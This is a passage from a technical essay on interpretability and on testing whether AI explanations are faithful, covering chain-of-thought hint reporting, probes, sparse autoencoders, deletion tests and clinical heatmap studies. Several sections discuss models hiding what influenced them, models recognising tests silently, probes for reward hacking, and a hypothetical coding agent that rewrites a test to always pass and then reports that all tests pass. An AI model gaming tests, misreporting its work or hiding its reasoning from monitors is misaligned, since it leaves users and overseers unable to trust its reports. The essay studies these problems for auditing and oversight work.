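| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 88.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 84.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 43.7% |
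| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 36.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 19.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale has the most faithful reasoning of the 12 models, and a developer who reads that reasoning will usually learn about the hint. But the model almost always leaves the hint out of its answer, so a user who reads only the answer is very unlikely to learn about it.

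Young says models suppress the acknowledgement, which seems too strong. The prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a reply of just "B" leaves no room to mention the professor. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a keyword, but that could reflect a terse style, which would leave the user as uninformed as suppression would.

The keyword search also somewhat exaggerates the difference between the reasoning and the answer. Its keywords include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which longer texts are more likely to contain by accident. If the chance is 2% for every 100 words, it is 33% for 2,000 words of reasoning, compared with 2% for a 100-word answer. Accidental matches could hardly produce a figure like 93% by themselves, but they could change the smaller figures a good deal.

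### What silence is worth

If a model admits in its reasoning that an answer came from a stolen answer key, that is a good reason to investigate, but a missing admission is harder to interpret. Suppose hints change a third of answers, and the model admits using the hint in 70% of those cases and in no others. Among the answers with no admission, 13% still came from the hint. If the model admits using only 25% of the hints that worked, the figure is 27%. That is close to the original third, so a missing admission should barely change what an auditor believes.

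The rate can also be much lower than 25%. According to Young, when the Anthropic team trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a higher reward, the reasoning mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. He also cites a study in which Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model's reasoning reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A good score on misleading hints may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model's reasoning reports influences that improve an answer. These tests also cover only influences that a researcher thought to plant.

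Results from open-weight models may overstate how much the newest systems' written reasoning reveals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can do more of the work without writing it down, a reader can check less of that work, even if the text is no less accurate.

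### Probes

Researchers can also examine a language model's internal activity, the list of numbers that represents each token at each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from these numbers. To build one, a researcher collects passages with and without the property, records the activity $h$ for each, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w\cdot h+b$ is positive when the property is present.

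A successful probe shows that the model's internal activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a model that scores CVs has two internal numbers. The first, $h_1$, measures experience, and the second, $h_2$, is +1 for men and −1 for women. One version of the model computes the score as $10h_1$ and another as $10h_1+2h_2$. A probe that reads $h_2$ identifies gender perfectly in both versions, although gender affects the score only in the second.

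A developer has to change $h_2$ and see whether the score changes to tell the two apart. In a real network, a changed output shows that the altered activity matters, provided the change hasn't pushed the network into a state it would never normally reach. An unchanged output is weaker evidence, because the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

The probe may also have learned the wrong property. If every lie in its training passages is short, a "lie detector" could be responding to length instead. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes need carefully chosen data and find correlations rather than causes.

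A probe can be useful for monitoring even if the signal it detects plays no part in causing the behavior, as long as the two keep occurring together. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at a task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports a clear internal signal and real-time detection. The title's claim that models "know" they are cheating needs more evidence than a probe's accuracy.

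A developer without labelled passages can sometimes use a single neuron, one of the network's units, as a detector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons based on what made them respond and what they added to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

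### How a sparse autoencoder works

With a probe, the researcher has to choose the property first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is trained to find properties without the researcher naming them. The method assumes that a model represents more properties than it has internal numbers, and that only a few of those properties are active at a time.

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record its activity $x$ for each token.
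2. Train an encoder to turn $x$ into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly all the entries are zero. Each entry is a feature.
3. Train a decoder to rebuild the activity by adding up one fixed vector $d_j$ per feature, so that $\hat{x}=\sum_j z_jd_j$.
4. Adjust both to minimise $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$ on average.

The first part of this loss penalises errors in rebuilding the activity, and the second penalises features for being active. Some newer designs set a fixed number of active features instead.

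An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activity well from features the model doesn't use. Suppose the model combines 3 units of "French", along the vector (1, 0), with 4 units of "legal", along (0, 1), giving the activity (3, 4). An autoencoder could rebuild this from those two features, with a penalty of 7λ. If it also has a feature along (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild the same activity from 5 units of that feature alone, with a penalty of only 5λ. Training favours the single feature, which someone might then label "French law", although the model kept the two properties separate.

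To label a feature, a program collects the passages that activate it most strongly and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. A second language model can then test the description by using it to predict which of 100 other passages activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing would score 0.5.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how researchers at Anthropic find a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, identify its important active features, and then watch for those features in other transcripts. This is difficult because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about punctuation or syntax.

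Der and colleagues averaged the activity over each message before training the autoencoder. In one example, a model answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The strongest ordinary features concerned arithmetic and digits, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features' description of a message 77% of the time. But averaging also discards detail, because the judge could use the averaged features to pick the right message out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features.

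### Features that are readable by chance

Scrambling an image network's weights showed that some heatmaps didn't depend on what the network had learned. Methods for explaining language models can have the same problem. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that probes and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

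Searching a long list of features can lead to the same error. Suppose a researcher has ten passages, five of them about law, and an autoencoder with 73,728 features. If separate coin tosses determined whether each feature responded to each passage, about 72 features would match the labels perfectly. With 20 passages, the expected number would be only 0.07.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of an autoencoder's score depends on what it has learned. They left the language model intact and started the autoencoder's vectors $d_j$ in random directions. They trained one version as usual and, in another, let training move each vector only a limited distance from its random start.

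| Measure | Fully trained | Vectors kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activity rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test swaps feature values between two cities, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". It succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

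Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. That is fair, but the restricted vectors were less random than "near random" suggests. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. In 2,304 dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given feature, but under this rule it can turn until its similarity to that feature is about 0.6. The encoder was also free to learn. When the researchers froze the vectors completely, the share of variation rebuilt fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, though the score for recognising concepts hardly changed. Reconstruction and editing scores therefore reflect some of what training adds, while recognising a concept from one feature looks like a very weak test.

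Their experiment with artificial data is more worrying because the true features were known. They mixed 3,200 features, some much more common than others, into lists of 100 numbers and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. Although all four accounted for about 71% of the variation, three found only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones, so autoencoders could miss the features a developer needs to detect a rare kind of misbehaviour.

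Better measures are possible. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, studied autoencoders for two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, using pictures in which people had labelled attributes such as a striped belly. Their method works in two steps:

1. Find the small group of features that best matches each attribute. A group is necessary because one feature may respond to stripes and another to bellies. The match counts only to the extent that it beats the match from an untrained autoencoder of the same size.
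2. Take pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. Check whether the matched features switch on when the stripes appear and off when they disappear.

In the study, only the raw matching score and the paired-image score reliably separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger autoencoders matched the labels better but tended to respond less accurately to the paired images, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Because the method needs human labels, it can confirm properties that people already had in mind but can't validate an unexpected discovery. Nobody has yet shown that the scores work equally well for language models, where a researcher would need pairs of passages that differ in just one respect.

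Some researchers now doubt that autoencoders are necessary. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons in modern models have one main job. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B is roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how weak a response one counts. Neurons have an important advantage because they are part of the model, while an autoencoder's features only approximate its activity. But a label for a neuron is still a person's or program's guess and needs the same tests as a label for a feature.

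### Translating activity into text

A person given a list of active features must still work out what they mean together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that produces a written description instead. It uses two copies of the language model. The first receives the internal activity at one point and writes a text about it, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activity is close to the original.

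This rewards text for carrying information, but not explicitly for being true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which "harbour" stands for French law. A text can also mix accurate statements with invented ones. Suppose it describes the user as a doctor from Lyon, but the second copy can reconstruct the activity equally well from "doctor" alone. The reconstruction then provides no evidence for "Lyon", which the first copy may have added because it made a plausible sentence.

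A developer can test whether the second copy used a statement in such a text by deleting the statement and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. If the text mentions that the user is a doctor, the developer can change the user's job in the prompt and see whether the description changes. To find out whether the model's answer depends on that information, the developer has to alter the internal activity and run the model from that point.

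During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions of its internal activity indicating that the model was treating a situation as a test when its written output didn't mention one. They used other interpretability methods and prompt changes to confirm their case studies. They also gave the tool to AI agents asked to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents using the comparison methods. This is good evidence that the descriptions help an investigation, though an agent can succeed with a description that is only partly true.

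The Jacobian lens is simpler and returns individual words. It multiplies the activity in a middle layer by a fixed table of averaged gradients, which estimates how that activity affects later stages of the model. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, and that discarding them made the lens more reliable at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A list of words leaves less room for an invented story than a paragraph does, but the lens applies the same averages to every input at a given layer, so it can misreport the model's activity on an unusual input.

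Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to research likely to help safety work now or within 18 months. The reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and the worry that models' written reasoning will reveal less. A complete account of a network has also proved difficult, he reports, which is a reason for caution about any claim to have read out everything a model is doing. He says that translating activity into text is proving more tractable. Tools that do this already underlie monitors that the company runs on its products, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move towards practical problems in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

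### A cheating coding agent

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs programs, to fix a bug. The agent rewrites a test so that it always passes, then writes in its final message that all tests pass.

The user can learn from the message only what the model reported. Running the program on a new input will show whether the bug is still there. If any visible reasoning describes rewriting the test, the user has a strong reason to open the test file. Even if the reasoning doesn't mention the test, the file is worth checking whenever a mistake would have serious consequences.

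The developer can lock the test file and run the agent again. If it then fixes the bug, being able to edit the file probably contributed to the cheating. If a feature labelled "faking success" was active, or a translation of the activity mentioned hard-coding the result, the developer has another hypothesis. Suppressing that feature and rerunning the agent several times would test whether the feature contributes to the cheating. As with steering Steerling's concepts, this wouldn't show that the label fully describes the feature.

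An auditor has to judge many runs, so they need to know the monitor's error rates. Suppose a probe catches 90% of cheating and raises a false alarm in 1% of honest runs, and one run in a thousand involves cheating. In 100,000 runs, the probe will catch 90 of the 100 cheating runs and flag 999 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. The auditor can treat an alarm as a reason to read the transcript, but shouldn't report it as a finding of cheating.

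A run without an alarm is much more reassuring, but only if the 90% applies to the kind of cheating this agent does. To estimate that, the auditor needs examples of known cheating that the probe wasn't trained on, preferably from the same model. If a company provides only final answers, the auditor can measure how often the program works but can't check any claim about why the agent acted as it did.

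## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Rerunning a model on a changed input can check one claim in an explanation. To compare methods, such as LIME and Grad-CAM, researchers use standard tests that make many such changes and combine the results into a score. These tests are more demanding than scrambling a network's weights, which can only show that a heatmap ignores what the network learned.

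### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two of the most popular tests. The deletion test replaces an image's pixels with a fixed value such as grey, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the model's score for the original class at each step. The result is the area under the curve of score against the fraction of pixels replaced. A small area is good, because the score falls early if the top-ranked pixels matter. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

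Neither test compares the heatmap with what a person would mark, so a heatmap that highlights the road under a car can score well if the network uses the road to recognise the car.

Suppose an image has five patches, and the model multiplies each patch's brightness by a weight and adds up the results.

| Patch | Weight | Brightness | Fall in score if black (0) | Fall in score if grey (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
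| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The original score is 10. Explanation A ranks the patches 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and explanation B ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1, 5. The table shows the score after each replacement. The area is the sum of the six scores, with the first and last counted at half their value, divided by 5.

| Explanation and replacement | Start | 1 patch | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
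|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, black | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| B, black | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| A, grey | 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 7 | 8.3 |
| B, grey | 10 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.7 |

A scores better than B when patches are replaced with black, but worse when they are replaced with grey, because patch 1 is already grey and replacing it changes nothing. Integrated gradients would produce A's ranking with a black baseline and B's with a grey one, so the test partly measures whether the method and the test use the same baseline. Random orders average 5.0 with black and 8.5 with grey. We need that comparison to see that A's 8.3 with grey is barely better than chance.

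Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem in a real image network, ResNet50. They ran the deletion test on over 15 explanation methods with 11 kinds of replacement, including noise, single colours and local averages. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favours a particular method.

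### Damaged images

When the score falls, the model may have lost evidence, or it may be reacting to the grey patches that now fill the image. Picard and colleagues, who credit this objection to Hooker and colleagues, measured how unusual each altered image was for the network. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range, since insertion starts with an image whose pixels have all been replaced. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Insertion rankings depended less on what replaced the pixels, but probably because they largely reflect how quickly each method restores an image the network can recognise.

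It is hard to find a replacement that avoids this. Replacements that removed more information also produced stranger images, and with most of those tested, the network confidently predicted a class even when the replacement filled the whole image. Realistic filling can leave the evidence in place. If a network identifies a husky by the snow behind it, for example, a program may fill the deleted background with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead compute a replacement image for each network that brings the network's final features close to zero. This achieved a better trade-off between removing information and keeping the image normal, but a half-replaced photograph still mixes original and artificial regions.

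The shape of the removed regions also matters. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided masking pixels independently when computing their heatmaps, because slight changes to pixels can greatly change a network's output. A speckled heatmap might therefore score well on the deletion test just because removing the pixels it marks fills the image with small holes. A fair random comparison should remove regions of the same size and shape as those the heatmap marks.

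Without a random order for comparison, readers can miss that an explanation method has failed completely. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), occlusion, which covers one region at a time and measures the effect, scored 0.154 on insertion for one network, worse than the 0.233 for a random order.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also reports that deletion favours sharp heatmaps, while insertion favours spread-out ones. The paper recommends deletion, but its own method did best on that test. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside insertion, did best on insertion. The results of Picard and colleagues give a more independent reason to prefer deletion, but only if the replacement removes the evidence.

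### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

For text, an explanation is often a rationale, a selection of words that supposedly led to the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures. If $p(x)$ is the model's probability for its predicted class on text $x$, and $r$ is the rationale, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

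where $x\setminus r$ is the text without the rationale. High comprehensiveness means that the model needed those words. Low sufficiency, despite the name, is the good result, because it means that the words alone nearly preserve the prediction. Here are two invented film reviews that a model classifies as negative:

| Review | Rationale | $p(x)$ | $p(x\setminus r)$ | $p(r)$ | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
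|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dull and dreadful" | "Dull" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "Not good" | "Not" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The word "dull" is enough for a negative prediction, but it isn't necessary, because "dreadful" remains if "dull" is removed. The word "not" is necessary but isn't enough alone. Highlighting the whole text gives a perfect sufficiency score of zero, so comparisons are only fair between rationales of similar length.

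Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features for which three tests each rank a different explanation best. One of the tests, infidelity, uses an explanation's feature scores to predict how changes to the input will affect the output, then averages the squared errors. In this example, it resets one feature at a time, while the other two tests use each explanation's top two features.

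| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of resetting any one feature. But features 3 and 4 can largely substitute for each other, so resetting either one lowers the model's output by at most 2 points, while resetting both lowers it by 19. Only the comprehensiveness test detects this joint effect. The infidelity result matters most to an applicant who can change one thing about her application, but an auditor looking for everything behind a refusal needs the other tests too.

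These scores are also easy to game, and a company could do so to pass an audit. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector for the test's shortened texts, so that the model can treat them differently. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness score from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention-based rationales and from 0.05 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words. The model's F1 score, which measures performance on the task itself, stayed at 58.2.

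### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain, or ROAR, to avoid testing a model on damaged inputs it has never seen:

1. Run the explanation method on every training and test example.
2. Remove the features it ranks highest.
3. Train a new model on the altered training data.
4. Compare its accuracy on the altered test data with the original model's accuracy.

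One test removes the features an explanation ranks as most important, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how much accuracy drops. A large drop is supposed to show that the explanation found important features. The new model has trained on inputs with missing features, so the unfamiliarity of such inputs shouldn't cause the drop. But its accuracy depends on the information left in the data, which may have little to do with what the original model used.

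Suppose two columns always hold the same value, and the original model uses only the first. A model trained with either column is right 90% of the time, and a model trained with neither is right 60%.

| Explanation | True of the original model? | Accuracy after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first column matters | Yes | 90% |
| Both columns matter | No | 60% |

The true explanation gets the worse score because the new model learns to use the second column. ROAR would be useful to a hospital deciding which measurements it can stop collecting, because it measures how well a model performs when retrained without them. It doesn't test which inputs an existing model uses, so it is the wrong test for an explanation of that model.

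Removal can also add information. If a heatmap accurately outlines a bird, the new network may learn to recognise the species from the shape of the hole. People often use post-hoc explanations when they have no access to the model, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, so they couldn't retrain it.

### Planting a known reason

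Researchers can test an explanation method by building a case where they know the correct explanation. For example, they could stamp a small mark on every training photograph of a dog, train a network, and check whether heatmaps highlight the mark. The network may not have learned to use the mark, so they first have to confirm that it does, for instance by adding the mark to photographs of cats and seeing whether the predictions change to "dog".

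*Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) scores explanations against a known answer by precision and recall. If the known answer is a mark covering 50 pixels, and the heatmap highlights 100 pixels, 40 of them in the mark, the precision is 40% and the recall is 80%. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes another measure, the median rank a method gives the informative features. It also warns that a model's gradients aren't a suitable answer key for methods that divide the model's output among the input features, because gradients and these methods measure different things.

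Planting a known reason in a model is the most direct test of whether a method can find what the model uses, just as planting hints is for written reasoning. The main doubt is whether a method that passes will also work on ordinary models, whose reasons are usually less simple than a stamp in the corner. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) gives some grounds for this doubt. It compares candidate accounts of which parts of a network perform a task, and looks for pairs in which the account with the better faithfulness score reproduces the network's behaviour less accurately on new examples. Such pairs occurred with all three scores tested. With one score, they were more common in ordinary pretrained networks than in a benchmark of partly artificial ones, although the two sets also differed in their tasks and candidate accounts.

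### How far methods and tests disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2024) compared six attribution methods on the same predictions. For a network trained on criminal-justice data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings. When they compared each method's top 11 words for a news article classifier, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time.

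On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad showed almost no agreement over individual pixels, with a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate. On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity to small changes in the input and the second estimates contributions relative to a baseline, so both could be right. Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them, so a developer can increase agreement on purpose.

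The tests also disagree with one another. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark that applies 20 measures of faithfulness, stability and simplicity to 17 explanation methods across images, 3D scans and point clouds. For each method, Klein and colleagues checked whether measures of the same property ranked it more consistently than random rankings would. For four of the methods on images, including occlusion and DeepLIFT, the measures did so in only about 27% of cases. The check used a 10% significance level, so random rankings would pass about 10% of the time. It may also miss moderate agreement, because each property had at most 11 measures.

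The measures agreed much more often about Kernel SHAP, but it did poorly on faithfulness for images. Klein and colleagues suggest starting with Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. It consistently ranked near the top for faithfulness and stability, so it seems a reasonable default for images. But LATEC only compares methods with each other, so the best of the 17 could still be unfaithful.

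Newer work hasn't resolved the conflict. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some faithfulness measures aren't reliable enough for real use. Shanklin and colleagues expect several measures to remain because each tests a different claim about the model. Their argument is persuasive for conflicts like the one in their four-feature example, but it doesn't justify using a measure whose scores mostly reflect damaged inputs.

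### What a test report should contain

Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, tested heatmaps for a network that diagnoses eye disease from photographs of the retina. They ran deletion and insertion on 20 images, five for each of four classes. Glaucoma had the best deletion score, 0.331, and cataract the worst, 0.640. They take the results as quantitative evidence that the heatmaps are faithful, but advise caution because the sample is small.

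The results don't include the value used to replace deleted pixels or a comparison with deletion in random order, and both could change the conclusion. The network's confidence never exceeded 0.716 on its test images, so a deletion score of 0.640 suggests that its confidence in cataract fell little as the image was deleted. The heatmaps may have been poor, but cataract also makes these photographs blurry and low in contrast, so deleting detail may have made them look more like cataract. Deleting pixels in random order would help distinguish these explanations, because confidence should stay high then too if the damage itself looks like cataract.

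A report should therefore give the replacement value, the size of the regions removed and the score for random regions of the same size. It should repeat the test with a second replacement value and add a different kind of test that matches how readers will use the explanation. If the results conflict, the report should include all of them.

The sample also has to be large enough to detect the difference that matters. Suppose the gap between two methods' deletion scores averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across images. With 20 images, the standard error is about 0.045, nearly as large as the gap. With 64 images, it falls to 0.025, half the gap.

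Averages can hide failures, so the report should also list the classes or kinds of input where the explanation did no better than random. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy published separate scores for each disease, so readers can see that the evidence is much weaker for cataract than for glaucoma.

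## Explanations for clinicians

Even a faithful heatmap of a retina helps a patient only if it leads the doctor to a better decision. The information a doctor needs depends on the task. A radiologist reading a scan can look at the evidence herself, so she mainly needs to know what the model found, where it is, and how often the model is right about such findings. A doctor who receives a risk score computed from a patient's records needs to know which values raised it, because one of them may be out of date or belong to someone else. A doctor who asks a language model for advice gets fluent reasons with every answer, but he needs statements he can check against the patient's chart or a published guideline.

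### Favourable ratings and measured benefit

Most of the evidence concerns images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In 37 of them, the explanations included feature attributions, mostly heatmaps. The table covers the studies that measured each outcome directly.

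| Outcome | Studies | Favourable results |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians find the explanation useful | 22 | 91% |
| They understand it | 33 | 76% |
| They trust the AI more | 33 | 73% |
| They make better decisions | 34 | 68% |
| They resist wrong predictions | 6 | 33% |

The 68% overstates the benefit of explanations, because it includes a trial in which nearly all the improvement came from the AI's prediction. In that trial (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, 2024), 35 neurosurgeons looked at brain scans and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, the surgeon gave an answer, could change it after seeing the AI's prediction, and could change it again after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap.

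Average accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap. The first increase was statistically significant, but the second could easily be chance. The AI scored 88% by itself.

After seeing just the prediction, the surgeons changed 44 decisions, eight of them (18%) for the worse. They changed only 13 of 759 decisions when they then saw a heatmap, and four of those changes (31%) were for the worse. These numbers are too small to show that heatmaps prompt worse changes than predictions. The surgeons may also have been reluctant to change their minds again after answering twice, so the trial could understate the effect of showing a heatmap together with the prediction.

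Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed because they included no reasons or descriptions of clinical features. A surgeon can already see where the tumour is, and a bright patch over it doesn't show why the network assigned it one grade rather than another. A careless choice of method probably isn't to blame, because Jin and colleagues had picked SmoothGrad from 16 methods for doing best in their test of faithfulness. Surgeons also couldn't spot errors by judging whether a heatmap looked right. In the published examples, they gave one heatmap for a wrong prediction an average of 4.1 out of 10 for matching their own judgment, and one for a correct prediction 3.1.

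Ud Din and colleagues also describe an emergency department that gave 45 physicians an accurate model's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. The physicians didn't change their diagnoses. In another study, 27 eye doctors often overestimated how well they understood the explanations, a good reason to discount the top rows of the table. About two thirds of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight at low risk of bias.

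Similar cases, counterfactual images and named concepts may help clinicians more than heatmaps. This is plausible, since a past case gives a doctor something to compare with the patient, but the evidence is thin. Seeing similar cases raised the accuracy of 16 readers from 78.8% to 80.9%. The strongest study of counterfactual images tested 118 people who weren't medical experts. The largest study of concepts reports how often 46 clinicians across six hospitals rated explanations of fetal ultrasound scans as useful.

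### Where medical heatmaps point

A heatmap might still save a radiologist time by pointing to the right place, which is hard to do in a 3D scan made up of many slices. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) had a radiologist rate 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps from a conventional 3D network and 150 attention maps from their own network, which processes each slice separately and then combines them. The radiologist did not know which method had produced each map.

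| Scans (50 of each) | Grad-CAM: right slice | Grad-CAM: core of lesion | Attention: right slice | Attention: core of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0 | 40 | 26 |
| Chest CT | 14 | 0 | 49 | 28 |
| Knee MRI | 0 | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| All | 37 | 0 | 136 | 57 |

The Grad-CAM heatmaps were nearly useless for finding a lesion. The attention maps were good at identifying the right slice, though in knees they almost never located the tear itself. Some of the gap may be due to the networks rather than the explanation methods. The conventional network diagnosed knees poorly, with an AUC of 0.69 compared with 0.85 for the new one, so it may have detected little evidence for a heatmap to show. A second radiologist might also have judged some of the maps differently.

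Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, took a different approach and built the map into the model. Their network for chest X-rays works as follows:

1. Divide the X-ray into 64 square patches.
2. Run the same network on each patch separately, which gives a positive or negative score for each possible finding.
3. Average the 64 scores for a finding and convert the average to a probability.

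Suppose there were only four patches, with scores of 6, 1, −2 and −1 for fluid around the lung. The average is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. If the first patch had scored 0, the average would have been −0.5 and the probability 38%. The map of patch scores therefore meets the agreement condition exactly. Changing one patch can't alter another's score, so a developer can also replace a patch with healthy tissue and see precisely what difference it makes. (Wienholt and colleagues can smooth the map by averaging over shifted copies of the X-ray, but the smoothed version no longer adds up to the original prediction.)

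The patch model is nearly as accurate as an ordinary network of the same type. Its average AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the ordinary network, across the ten findings that radiologists had outlined for testing. Across all 14 categories it was 0.902 compared with 0.911, with pneumonia the main exception. The patch model can't combine evidence from distant patches, which is a handicap for conditions such as pulmonary congestion, where a radiologist considers heart size together with changes in both lungs.

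The highest point on the patch map fell inside the radiologists' outline 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 81.4% for a human radiologist. The patch map also overlapped better with the outlines when the comparison included false alarms and missed findings. When the comparison included only findings that were present and that the map marked, a variant of Grad-CAM did better, with an overlap of 0.238 against 0.168 for the patch map.

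Wienholt and colleagues warn against treating these figures as measures of faithfulness. They imagine a network that detects fractures perfectly because every X-ray with a fracture carries the letter "R" and every other X-ray carries an "L". A faithful heatmap would highlight the letter and never the fracture. A method that highlighted bones at random would hit some fractures and score better, even though its heatmaps would always be wrong about what the network used.

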